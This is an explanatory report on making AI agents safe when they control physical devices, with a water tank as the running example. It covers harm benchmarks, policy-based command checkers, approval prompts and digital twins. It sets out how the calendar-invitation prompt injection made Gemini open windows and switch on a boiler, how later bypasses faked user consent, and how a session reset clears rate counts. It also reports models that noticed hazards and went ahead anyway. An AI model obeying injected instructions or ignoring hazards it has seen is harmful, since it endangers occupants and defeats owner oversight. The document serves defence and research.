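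The first column probably overstates how well the models recognise danger. The question draws attention to danger, and every instruction in that part of the test was hazardous, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100 per cent. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by mixing safe actions with unsafe ones. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 99 per cent of the unsafe actions, but also 23 per cent of the safe ones. Qwen3-32B was better balanced, flagging 92 per cent of the unsafe actions and 7 per cent of the safe ones. Some models can therefore distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones, so the gap between what models judge to be safe and what they do needs another explanation.

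Chang and colleagues examined the short notes that the models wrote as they worked. In 49 per cent of the 1,224 harmful runs, the notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In another 26 per cent, they mentioned it without any sign of concern, as when a model planned to put something down "just left of the baby". In 16 per cent, the model identified a danger and went ahead, usually trying to work around it. In the remaining 9 per cent, the model misread the scene, for example by taking a lit stove to be off. Because the models wrote each note after choosing their actions, a hazard's absence from the notes doesn't prove that the model failed to detect it.

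The strongest models fail differently from the weak ones. In about two thirds of Claude Fable 5.2's harmful runs, it identified a danger and went ahead anyway. In one, it kept the robot arm away from a baby but put medicine beside the baby. Tasks that could lead to poisoning were the hardest for the twelve models as a group, which refused only 7 per cent of them and caused harm in 61 per cent. Putting a closed bottle on a table looks harmless, and the danger comes from what the baby might do later. Similarly, opening a valve is an ordinary act, but it can flood a basement minutes later.

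When the researchers reminded the models in the prompt that the people, babies and animals in the images were living beings, harm fell from 37 to 30 per cent of runs. Asking the models to write out their reasoning before acting made almost no difference. The researchers had set the models' own reasoning effort to low, so the models might do better at a higher setting, which is slower and more expensive.

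Improving a model's skills can also make it more harmful. The researchers tested a second kind of model, which moves the arm directly instead of calling tools. After they trained one of these, π0.5, on harmless demonstrations, it completed more of the safe tasks, but its harm rate on the hazardous ones rose from 19 to 35 per cent.

### What a robot arm can show about a valve

In LBJ-Bench, Qwen3-VL-235B rarely caused harm because it failed at 94 per cent of the hazardous tasks, which required it to control a robot arm. It would not have this difficulty with a space heater, which can be turned on through a cloud platform with a single tool call. An owner therefore can't take reassurance from the model's low harm rate, and has reason to worry about how rarely it refused.

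The arm also had cameras, whereas an agent that works through a cloud platform may receive only "heater off, 17 °C", with no mention of the curtain hanging against the heater. In LBJ-Bench, harm occurred most often when the danger was visible only in the image (50 per cent of runs, compared with 25 per cent when the instruction stated it). Without an image or a suitable sensor, even a careful model can't notice such a danger, but it could still ask the owner whether anything is near the heater.

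CAPSafe comes closer to cloud control because the models received a written description of every object and its condition, with no images. They had to plan whole household jobs safely, such as heating a slice of potato in a microwave that has a metal spoon inside. An average job took 22 steps and involved 12 possible hazards. Gemini 3 Pro finished 78 per cent of the jobs safely, and none of the other eight models reached 65 per cent. Some hazards were as mild as leaving the fridge open, so many of these failures would do little damage. But the models were given every relevant fact, and an agent in a real home never has them all.

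An owner can't use either simulation to estimate how likely an agent is to start a fire. LBJ-Bench's simulator has no heat or flames and counts the box on the burner as harm in itself. Neither simulation includes the late messages, out-of-date readings and jammed valves of a real installation. The results are more useful for comparing models. They are also a good reason not to treat a model's answer to "is this safe?" as proof that it will act safely.

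### The calendar invitation

In February 2025, three researchers told Google that they could operate the appliances in someone's home by sending that person a calendar invitation. They published the details that August in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), which describes 14 attacks on assistants that run on Google's Gemini models. In three of the attacks, the assistant opened the windows, switched on a boiler or turned on the lights in an apartment. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

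The attacker needs the victim's email address to send a calendar invitation, and puts the instructions in its title. The assistant reads the title only after the victim asks about upcoming events, when it fetches event titles from the calendar. In the demonstrations, the attacker instructed the assistant to wait for an ordinary reply such as "thanks" before operating the device.

Google had designed the assistant with some protection against this. A central model plans the work and hands tasks to separate agents for the calendar, the home and so on. Those agents can't start one another, and they don't share their working text. But each agent passes its results to the central model, and the calendar agent's results contained the attacker's words.

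The central model treated an invitation title written by a stranger as though it came from the user, because it had arrived through Google's own calendar agent. The home agent then treated the central model's request as the user's, and the boiler carried out the home agent's command. The attack depends on the user's calendar accepting the invitation, but many people never change the setting that controls whose invitations appear.

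Nassi and colleagues rated the risks using a method adapted from the car industry, which combines an attack's impact with its likelihood. They rated opening the windows as critical, because a burglar could climb in or someone could photograph the occupants. They rated the attacks on the boiler and the lights as high. Ten of the 14 attacks were rated high or worse, mainly because they needed no special equipment and less than a day's preparation.

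These ratings are the researchers' judgements about one kind of home. They rated the boiler's effect on safety as moderate because they assumed it would have little effect on the apartment. A space heater next to a curtain should be rated higher.

### Google's fixes and the attacks that followed

Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in a statement that the paper prints in full, although the researchers had filmed them working. The company still extended the assistant's requests for confirmation to risky operations, including device control, and improved its detection of suspicious links. It also added a classifier, a program that tries to recognise and filter out malicious instructions. Google then reran the original attacks and many variations to check that the defences held.

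Nassi and colleagues proposed further defences. The assistant could require the user's approval for any action that follows the reading of outside material. It could also work out its response twice, with and without the outside text, and ask the user if the resulting actions differ. If "what's on my calendar?" leads the assistant to open a window only when it has read a particular invitation, the invitation is the likely cause. The researchers also suggested a countdown with a cancel button, and a button to reverse the action afterwards. Reversing the action can close a window, but it can't undo a break-in that happened while the window was open.

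With the main defences in place, the researchers lowered their rating for the windows to medium and for the boiler and lights to low. They reasoned that an attacker would need expertise in AI, a cluster of powerful processors and months of preparation. They did not test this estimate.

Researchers soon found ways around Google's actual defences, which were not identical to the proposed set. In August 2025, the security firm SafeBreach reported another weakness to Google. It could make Gemini act as if a user had consented to an action, such as operating a smart-home device, when the user had agreed to something else. Google dealt with it that November, according to ETtoday's *Gemini語音助理爆安全漏洞！智慧家庭設備恐輕易被遠端操控* (2026). In January 2026, another firm, Miggo Security, disclosed that a calendar invitation had again been used to get past Gemini's protections. This attack exposed private meeting data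 but did not affect any devices, as SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) explains. Miggo's head of research said the attack worked despite the changes Google made after the first one, Android Authority reported. Google has since blocked it too.

Google fixed each weakness after researchers reported it, but the next team found another. Owners should therefore assume that somebody will eventually get an instruction past the model's defences. The consent weakness also shows that a confirmation protects people only if they can see what they are confirming. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should write the question from the command, for example "Open the tank valve for 5 minutes?", because a model that has been tricked may describe the action misleadingly.

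### How each failure shows itself

Some failures are obvious in a log, while others look like success, and mistakes with units can be either kind. If the valve's tool expects minutes and the agent sends 300, meaning seconds, a range check will reject the five-hour fill. If the tool expects seconds and the agent sends 5, meaning minutes, the number is within the permitted range and the platform reports success, but the tank gains only about three litres.

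Test writers can also confuse units. One HomeBench instruction is to lower a media player's volume from 28 "by 3 percent". The expected answer is 25, which is three steps lower on the volume scale, but 3 per cent of 28 is less than one step. GPT-4o set the volume to 20, which is wrong on either reading.

| Failure | Example | How it shows itself | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong device | The owner asks for the tank and the agent opens the garden sprinkler's valve | The platform reports success, but the tank's level does not rise | Permission for the tank's valve only; a level reading after the command |
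| Wrong unit | The agent sends 300 seconds as 300 minutes, or 5 minutes as 5 seconds | An absurdly long duration, or a fill that ends almost at once | A range check for the long fill; a level reading for the short one |
| Impossible request carried out | The owner asks the agent to drain a tank that has no drain valve, and the agent opens the inlet instead | An error if the agent invents a device; an unexpected change if it picks a real one | A check against the list of devices for an invented one; a confirmation that names the valve for a real one |
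| Hazard not noticed | The agent fills the tank while a plumber has the outlet pipe off | The command and its result look normal until somebody finds water on the floor | A leak sensor that cuts the valve's power; a switch on the valve that the plumber turns off before starting work |
| Outside instruction obeyed | An invitation tells the agent to open the valve | A valid command that nobody in the house asked for, often soon after the agent has read outside text | Approval for any device command that follows outside text; fixed limits on how much water the agent can let in |

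## Checking each command before it is sent

A command checker is an ordinary program between the AI agent and the platform that accepts or rejects each command by fixed rules. It can apply several of the remedies in that table. If the owner put the limits in the agent's prompt instead ("never fill the tank above 800 litres"), the model would have to enforce them on itself, and a hidden instruction that led it to open the valve could also lead it to ignore the limit. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* therefore advises developers to treat the model as untrusted. Another program has to run the model's tool calls anyway, so that program is a good place for the rules.

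The checker, not the agent, should hold the credential for the valve. Otherwise the agent could skip the checks by sending commands straight to the platform.

### Nine checks for the tank

| Check | Rule for the tank | A command it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Allowed action | The agent may open or close the tank's valve and do nothing else | Restart the controller |
| 2. Data type | The duration is a whole number, and the command has no extra fields | Open for "a while" |
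| 3. Unit | The command states its unit, which must be minutes | Open for 300, with no unit |
| 4. Range | At least 1 minute and at most 5 | Open for 300 minutes |
| 5. Fresh reading | The latest level reading is less than a minute old | Any opening while the sensor is offline |
| 6. State | The valve is shut, the level rose after the previous opening, and this one will end at 800 litres or below | Open for 5 minutes at 700 litres |
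| 7. Rate | At least 10 minutes have passed since the last accepted opening | An agent that retries every few seconds |
| 8. Total | At most 5 minutes of opening in any hour, and 15 in any day | A fourth 5-minute fill in one day |
| 9. Approval | A person approves any opening that takes the hour's total above 2 minutes | A 5-minute fill that the owner doesn't want |

The order matters because the later checks depend on the earlier ones. The checker can't compare 300 with a limit of five until it has confirmed that both are in minutes. Approval comes last so that nobody has to consider a command the rules would refuse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends a similar sequence, in which rules that always refuse come first, rules that always accept come second, and a person decides only what is left.

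A "close" command needs only the first check. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) recommends that a checker refuse everything when its rules are unavailable. That is right for opening this valve, but the checker should not refuse a "close" command for that reason.

For the fifth and sixth checks, the checker should read the level itself rather than accept a figure from the model, which may be invented and is always a little old. Monov and Myumyun (2026), in *Deterministic Edge Control for AI Agents via Model Context Protocol over MQTT*, timed six OpenAI models as they turned on a living-room light. The average time from request to action ranged from 5 to 34 seconds, depending on the model. Their system also checks the structure of each command, but a wrong number in the right format still passes, so they are wrong to write that this check "completely blocks" hallucinated actions.

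The state check uses simple arithmetic to predict the tank's level after a fill. A five-minute fill adds 200 litres, so the checker accepts the command at 600 litres and refuses it at 601. Even if high mains pressure raises the amount added to 250 litres, the fill ends at 850, still below the float switch. For equipment more complicated than a tank, a simulation can make the prediction instead. The checker also requires that the level rose after the valve last opened, because a stuck sensor could keep sending recent readings of 600 litres all night.

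When the checker refuses a command, it should give the agent a reason, as the firmware does. Some designs hide the reason so that an attacker can't learn the rules by probing them, but few of a water tank's rules need to be secret.

### Why the checker has to keep count

The first six checks test each command on its own. Suppose the tank holds 600 litres and the agent requests five minutes of filling, which would bring the level to exactly 800. A second later it sends the same request. No water has arrived yet, so the level still reads 600, the valve still reports "closed", and the second request passes the same six checks. If the firmware runs the two commands one after the other, the valve will let in 400 litres and fill the tank to its brim at 1,000 litres, unless the float switch stops the flow at 900.

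The rate limit stops the second command as long as the checker starts counting when it accepts the first one, rather than when the valve finishes. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes the same problem with money, where three transfers of $2,000 arrive at once under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished yet. Adding up requests instead means the third is denied.

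A rate limit still needs a daily limit on total filling time. Suppose somebody leaves a hose running from the tank overnight at 15 litres a minute. The level keeps dropping, so each refill is justified and raises the level as expected. If the rate limit allows five minutes of filling in every ten, the valve can supply an average of 20 litres a minute, enough to keep the hose running indefinitely. Over eight hours, the hose would drain 7,200 litres. With a daily limit of 15 minutes, the valve adds 600 litres and then stays shut.

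Hospitals combine the same two limits on pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers. In *Ethnicity and OPRM variant independently predict pain perception and patient-controlled analgesia usage*, a press of the button delivered one milligram of morphine, and the pump then blocked further doses for five minutes. It also limited the total to 10 milligrams an hour, while the five-minute wait alone would have allowed 12. In *Postoperative Opioid-Free Multistep Opiranserin Infusion Versus Fentanyl Patient-Controlled Analgesia*, pump records from 26 patients show that the wait blocked 103 of 308 requested doses.

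### A test on a smart lamp

Yang (2026), in *Device Context Protocol*, tested simple checks on commands that language models had produced. In Yang's protocol, a device's maker lists every action the device accepts, the type, unit and range of each value, and the permission each action needs. A program called the Bridge compares each tool call with this description before anything reaches the device. This comparison roughly covers the first four checks in the table.

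The test device was a smart lamp with functions to set its brightness, change its text label and restart it. Yang used 60 prompts designed to cause bad calls, ten in each of six categories, and ran each three times on five models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax. The prompt-injection category followed attack templates from AgentDojo, an established security test. The models produced 675 usable tool calls. Yang put every call through the Bridge, plain MCP, a version of MCP for small devices, and a carefully written description in OpenAPI, a common format for describing web services.

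In 138 of the calls, a model tried to restart the lamp without permission. The Bridge rejected all 138, and the two MCP setups rejected none. Of 160 calls produced by prompt injection, the Bridge rejected 125, or 78 per cent, and the MCP setups rejected two. The checks added no measurable delay. On the same chip, a command and its reply took 15.60 milliseconds with the checks and 15.59 milliseconds in a plain format without them.

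These figures need some deflating. Yang was testing Yang's own design, on one lamp, without any of the leading American models. In an early run, the Bridge caught only 30 per cent of the injection calls, against about 50 for OpenAPI, because the protocol had no way to limit the length or characters of a text field. Yang added both limits and ran the same calls again. In the final results, the OpenAPI description rejected exactly as many calls as the Bridge in both categories. The gain therefore comes from writing the rules down, and an owner can do that without adopting the protocol. (Yang's case for the protocol is that it fits on chips far too small for OpenAPI software.)

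The perfect score on permissions is also less impressive than it looks, because comparing an action's name with a list should work every time. Plain MCP scored zero because its tool descriptions contain no such list.

The 78 per cent figure doesn't apply to a valve. In 153 of the 160 injection calls, the model copied the attacker's text into the lamp's label instead of following it, and 118 of those texts broke the new limits on length or characters. The other seven calls tried to restart the lamp. An injected command to open a valve for five minutes has the right type, unit and range, so checks like these would always accept it.

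The Bridge rejected only 11 per cent of the calls in the out-of-range category and 6 per cent in the confused-units category, mostly because the models had corrected the wrong values before sending them. For example, when told to set the brightness to 200, they usually sent 100. Yang also acknowledges that the protocol's permissions don't limit how often an agent may act, so they would allow both of the five-minute openings that fill the tank to the brim.

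### Policy engines

For one valve, the nine checks fit in a short program. A company whose agents use hundreds of tools would have these rules scattered across many programs, where nobody could review them together. A policy engine keeps the rules in one place, written in a language designed for them, and checks each tool call against them.

Cedar is AWS's open-source language for these rules. The company made it generally available as a control on AI agents on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway intercepts each tool call and asks the engine for a decision. In Cedar, the range and level rules for the tank might look like this:

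```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"tank-agent",
  action == Action::"open_valve",
  resource == Valve::"tank-1"
)
when {
  context.minutes >= 1 &&
  context.minutes <= 5 &&
  context.level + 40 * context.minutes <= 800
};
```

The model supplies the number of minutes, but the program that calls Cedar must get the level from the sensor and pass it in.

Cedar allows a command only if a rule permits it, and a "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. If the owner forbids filling while a leak sensor is wet, no other rule can allow it. The language has no loops and no memory, so its decisions are repeatable and software can search a set of rules for contradictions.

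Plain Cedar also can't count because it has no memory, a limit that *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier tool calls. A Dogwood rule could forbid an opening if the minutes requested in the past hour, including the new request, total more than five. But the engine needs a trustworthy record of past events, and the automatic search for contradictions doesn't work on rules that use history. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system built on another engine, Open Policy Agent, that can also limit how many times an agent calls a function.

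AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that the count in AWS's service covers only one session, and that the caller chooses the session's ID, so a caller can reset the count by starting a new session. An agent that starts a session for each conversation could get another five minutes for the valve every time. Adding or changing a history rule also ends the open sessions, and the new ones begin with an empty history, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. The owner of a tank should therefore keep one running total for the valve, covering every agent, app and conversation, where no agent or app can edit it.

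Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, measured how a Cedar-based checker affects agents. They ran 3,621 trials in which four language models used mock versions of two office systems. In the main comparison, protected data leaked or a forbidden action went through in 57.6 per cent of trials without the checker and 0.2 per cent with it. With the checker, the agents fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9 per cent compared with 79.1, but more of their work was both useful and safe. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which has a production version of the checker. They didn't test running totals, approval by a person or physical devices, but the choice of test is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

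### Asking a person

Asking a person to approve each command is the weakest of the nine checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and were asked to approve its commands. One prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

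Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which caught 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers worked in a prepared environment with nothing of their own at stake, so owners may be more careful with their own devices. But Anthropic's records of ordinary use are consistent with the test results. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude shows them, perhaps because plans appear less often and are worth reading. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

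Hospitals have much longer experience with warnings that people can dismiss. An infusion pump, which drips medicine into a vein, compares the programmed dose with two kinds of limit. Staff can override a soft limit, but not a hard one. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions from 2014 to 2020 and found that staff overrode 92.9 per cent of soft-limit alerts. Many of these overrides were probably right, since a doctor may want an unusual dose. Hard limits accounted for 68 per cent of the alerts that led staff to change the settings, but the researchers, who work for the pump maker Baxter, counted every hard-limit alert as a change.

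Hard limits do stop some serious mistakes. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) reports that hard limits on infusion pumps in a ward for newborns blocked 160 attempts to exceed the maximum dose, some by a factor of up to 29. But staff ran 13 per cent of infusions in a basic mode without dose limits, partly because the pump's list lacked fluids that the ward used. An owner whose checker keeps refusing sensible fills will also find a way around it, so the limits have to leave room for normal use.

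What the prompt shows also makes a difference. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products consist of a raw command on a single line. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers a total of 960 requests from an office agent to approve or deny. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, often only in combination with earlier steps, as when the agent sent an approved recipient a file that it had built from forbidden data. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

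| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, plus a sentence stating the combined result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

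Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last drop, from 32.5 to 24.2 per cent, may be due to chance, because the study was too small to rule that out. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The tank's two fills are a case of the same kind. "Open the valve for 5 minutes?" looks harmless both times, and only the resulting level gives the second one away. A better request, written by the checker and not by the model, might read:

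```
You asked: "Get the house ready for Friday's guests."
Command: open the tank valve for 5 minutes
Level now: 590 litres, measured 20 seconds ago
Level afterwards: about 790 litres (limit 800)
Valve already open today: 6 minutes
Read just before this request: email from an unknown sender
```

The approval should cover that one command, once, and lapse after a few minutes. Before sending the command, the checker should repeat checks five to eight, because somebody may have filled the tank before the owner approved the request. Approval shouldn't override a limit. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, an approver can release a waiting request but not one that the owner's rules have blocked.

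Letting people set their own rules in advance may not protect them better than asking about each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately let 40 per cent of the excess actions through. A second group, who first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, let about 60 per cent through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes. Some of the excess actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and people may have welcomed them. Yan also put the later recruits only in the group with standing rules, so assignment wasn't fully random.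 Even so, an owner who chooses "ask" for the valve is only postponing the decision about what to allow.

People also switch prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and the user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

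A household that uses 400 litres a day needs the valve open for ten minutes a day. The tank's rules let the agent spread this over five hours, at two minutes an hour, without asking anybody. The owner gets a request only when the agent tries to fill the tank faster than that, perhaps a few times a month.

### When the rules don't fit the situation

Fixed rules can't cover every situation, because whether a command is safe can depend on the circumstances. Opening a window is harmless on most days, but during a storm it can let in rain that ruins the floor.

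If the owner can foresee the condition and measure it, it can become another rule. For example, *From Ideal to Real* (2026) includes a logical formula that requires the window to be closed whenever the home is in "away" mode. A storm rule would need a wind or rain sensor, and it should block commands to open the window if the sensor stops reporting. Similarly, the morphine pump in *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia (VPIA)* pauses when the patient's oxygen level or pulse crosses a safety threshold, and afterwards waits longer between doses. Some faults emerge only over a sequence of events, and a rule needs a record of earlier events to catch them. *SmartBench* (2026), a test of language models in smart homes, separates these from faults visible in a single snapshot of the home.

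A language model can help with conditions that nobody wrote down, as long as it can only make the rules stricter. In *Trident* (2026), a model reads the user's request and writes narrower rules for that one task. An approved call may break these narrower rules, but no call may break the fixed rules that an administrator wrote beforehand. If a user asks to air the house on a stormy day, such a model might allow only the windows on the sheltered side to open. If its rules don't account for the storm, the household is no worse off than with the fixed rules alone.

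A stricter rule isn't always safer, though. If gas is leaking during a storm, someone should open the window at once, but a rule that blocks the command to open it means they can only do so by hand. Every device with a rule like that needs a working manual control.

The limits cap the damage from problems nobody foresaw, such as the plumber having removed the outlet pipe. The checker will accept the agent's next fill, but the valve closes after two minutes, so only 80 litres run onto the floor. The checker will not open the valve again because the water level has not risen.

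## Using a simulation or digital twin to choose and test commands

The checker's rule for the water level is already a simple simulation, since it predicts how full the tank will be after each fill. A more detailed simulation can include the household's hourly water use, and an agent can use it to compare several commands before sending one. The predictions from both will be wrong if the valve no longer passes 40 litres a minute.

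### Model, shadow and twin

Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, found that researchers had no common understanding of the term "digital twin". They sorted earlier work by how closely the simulation and the equipment were connected, which comes down to which way data flows without a person's help:

| Arrangement | How readings reach the simulation | How commands reach the tank | What a wrong flow figure does |
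|---|---|---|---|
| Digital model | A person enters them | A person sends them | Produces a wrong forecast |
| Digital shadow | Automatically | A person sends them | Produces a wrong forecast, beside live readings that contradict it |
| Digital twin | Automatically | Automatically | Puts too much or too little water in the tank |

By this strict definition a twin has to send commands, and Kritzinger and colleagues found few publications about systems that did. (Despite their names, AWS's device shadow and Azure's device twin simulate nothing.)

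With a digital model or digital shadow, a person reads the forecast before anything moves, and may remember that a plumber worked on the valve yesterday. A digital twin acts on its forecast without that check, so an error in one number means the wrong amount of water at every fill until somebody corrects it.

### Propose, simulate, validate

An agent can also use a simulation to improve a command before sending it. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, describe a loop for industrial plants that would work like this on the tank:

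1. A monitoring program detects that the level is too low and calls the agent.
2. The agent proposes a move, such as opening the valve for eight minutes from 600 litres.
3. A simulation runs the move and predicts a level of 920 litres.
4. A validator compares the prediction with the limits and rejects the move, giving the reason.
5. The agent receives the reason in a new prompt and proposes five minutes, which passes.

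If the agent uses up its tries without an acceptable move, a cautious fallback policy or a human operator takes over.

That last step is what protects the equipment, but neither of the paper's two experiments used it. When the agent ran out of tries, the software kept its last plan in one experiment and applied the best available action in the other. If the validator has rejected a proposal, the software should never send it to a real valve just because it was the last one.

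The first experiment used finite state machines. A finite state machine is a list of the conditions a system can be in and the permitted moves between them. A tank with a leak, for example, might have to go through "shut off" and "repaired" before it can return to "filling". Language models had to find a permitted route from a fault to normal operation in randomly generated machines with 4 to 25 states and 4 to 300 moves. The abstract gives the number of machines as 180, but the results cover ten sizes with 20 machines each, which makes 200. Averaged over the ten sizes, the models did as follows:

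| Model | Valid route at the first attempt | Valid route within five retries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, a small open model | 53% | 61% |

Retrying helped Llama much less. On the largest machines, it found a valid route at the first attempt a quarter of the time. It succeeded within six attempts only 30 per cent of the time, compared with the 82 per cent (1 − 0.75⁶) expected if every attempt had the same independent chance. Some machines are harder than others, which explains part of the gap. Vyas and Mercangöz also found that most retries repeated a route the agent had already tried, although the prompt said to avoid it. An agent that proposes the same rejected command twice has probably stopped making progress, so the fallback may as well take over.

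The perfect scores came from an experiment in which the simulation could not be wrong, because the list of permitted moves completely defined the environment. An ordinary search algorithm would also have found the shortest route every time, in a small fraction of the three or four seconds GPT-4o took. The experiment is good evidence that specific feedback helps a capable model repair a plan, but it gives no reason to use a language model where somebody has already listed every permitted move.

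### Two heaters and a standard controller

The second experiment involved real equipment, two small laboratory heaters with a fan blowing on one of them. The controller had to hold their average temperature at a target. Vyas and Mercangöz compared language models with a PID controller, the standard industrial kind, which sets its output from the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. They also ran the test on a simulation of the heaters. The average errors, in degrees and weighted by time, were:

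| Controller | Real heaters | Simulated heaters |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | Not tested | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | Not tested | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | Not tested | 2.12 |

The abstract describes the language models' performance as "similar" to PID. That is fair for the real heaters, where GPT-3.5's error was about a third larger than PID's, but generous for the simulated ones, where it was nearly three times as large. The paper gives only one figure for each set-up, so GPT-3.5's lead over the newer GPT-4o may be due to chance. Much stronger models have since replaced all the language models tested.

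The delays are more worrying than the errors. Each decision was meant to cover 30 seconds, but on the real heaters the agent took 34 seconds on average to reach one, and 73 at worst. Meanwhile the heaters kept running on the previous command, so the temperatures no longer matched the agent's predictions, which led to more retries and longer delays. With the simulated heaters the average was 12 seconds, and the researchers paused the simulation while the agent worked, which hides this problem. A simulated tank should keep filling while the agent works, because an open valve lets in another 23 litres in 34 seconds.

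Vyas and Mercangöz also had a language model predict the temperature, and compared its predictions with the results of the heater's equations. The prediction was off by a tenth of a degree after three seconds and by 3.3 degrees after 30 seconds. Between those two times, the equations give a rise of about half a degree, but the model predicted a rise of 3.7 degrees. In one printed example, a model added up the heat going into the heaters but left out the heat escaping from them. Ordinary code should therefore calculate the result of any command a language model suggests.

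The printed prompts still left much of that arithmetic to language models, including checking whether a move would bring the temperature closer to the target. One prompt tells the power validator to accept outputs up to 30, while the heaters' limit is 0.3 watts. The figures agree if 30 is a percentage, but the prompt gives no unit.

According to the abstract, an ablation (a test with one part removed) showed that the retry loop was critical for the heaters, but the paper contains no results from running the heaters without the loop. The closest evidence is the difference between first and final attempts on the state machines, which involve no heating or cooling. Vyas and Mercangöz conclude that PID is still best where a control loop needs fast responses, and suggest that language models start as advisers.

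### Agents on a laboratory production line

In Xia (2026), *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Stuttgart, the twin instead connects the agent to a laboratory production line. The twin turns raw signals into text such as "workpiece detected" and lists the functions the agent may call. The agent therefore depends on the twin for all its information about the line and for its controls.

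In an early study, the line carried out 88 per cent of the plans that a language model had written for 50 different tasks. In a later study of single commands, GPT-4o chose the right one in 81 of 100 situations, including every routine situation but only 41 per cent of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors. In one case, a conveyor had failed to move forward. The model should have alerted a supervisor, but it ran the conveyor backwards to clear a possible jam. Human raters gave its reasoning three points out of five, so a wrong command can come with a fairly convincing explanation.

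Xia then trained the models further on recorded pairs of events and correct commands, and GPT-4o's score rose to 100 per cent in both groups. It's hard to know how far this large improvement extends, because an exception that resembles the training examples is less of a surprise to the model. Xia also warns that such training changes a model's behaviour on every input, including ones nobody tested. One of the weaker models, from Mistral, improved on routine situations after training but fell from 19 to 9 per cent on exceptions, or from six right answers to three out of about 32.

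These scores measure how well agents choose commands, and no simulation screened the commands first. Xia leaves combining simulation with formal checks to future work. In another study in the thesis, agents adjusted a simulated mixing process. Xia cautions that if the simulation oversimplifies the process, the agents may choose settings that look plausible but are physically invalid.

### When the simulated tank no longer matches the real one

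This can happen with the tank if a plumber services the valve, which then passes 55 litres a minute instead of 40, and nobody updates the simulation. With 600 litres in the tank, the twin requests a five-minute fill and predicts a level of 800 litres, but the level reaches 875. The valve closes on time, the platform reports success, and the level stays too low to trip the float switch at 900 litres.

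None of the earlier checks catches the error. The checker uses the same 40 litres a minute, so it accepts the command. Its requirement that the level rose after the previous opening is also met. Trying more commands in this simulation doesn't help the agent, because the predictions are all too low. There is also almost no spare room left in the tank. If mains pressure increases the flow by another quarter, a five-minute fill from 600 litres would reach 944 litres, and only the float switch would stop it.

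The software can detect the problem by comparing each prediction with the measured level. As before, the difference between two readings may be wrong by up to 10 litres. If nobody is drawing water, the simulation predicts a rise of 40*t* litres after *t* minutes, so a measured rise of more than 40*t* + 10 litres means the prediction is wrong. The serviced valve raises the level by 55*t* litres, so the measured rise is at least 55*t* − 10. This exceeds 40*t* + 10 once *t* is more than 20/15 minutes, or 80 seconds. The tank then holds about 673 litres, and the software can close the valve with plenty of room left.

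Water use can hide the error. If somebody draws ten litres a minute, the level rises by only 45, and the comparison may take four minutes to detect the error. At 15 litres a minute, the most this household ever draws, the level rises by exactly the 40 that the simulation predicts when nobody is using water, so the comparison cannot detect the error. A flow meter on the inlet pipe avoids this problem because it measures the valve's flow directly.

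The owner also has to decide how much error to tolerate. High mains pressure sometimes raises the normal flow from 40 to 50 litres a minute, and a strict comparison would treat that as a fault. Raising the limit to 50*t* + 10 stops these false alarms, but it can then take four minutes to detect the serviced valve, by which time the tank holds 820 litres.

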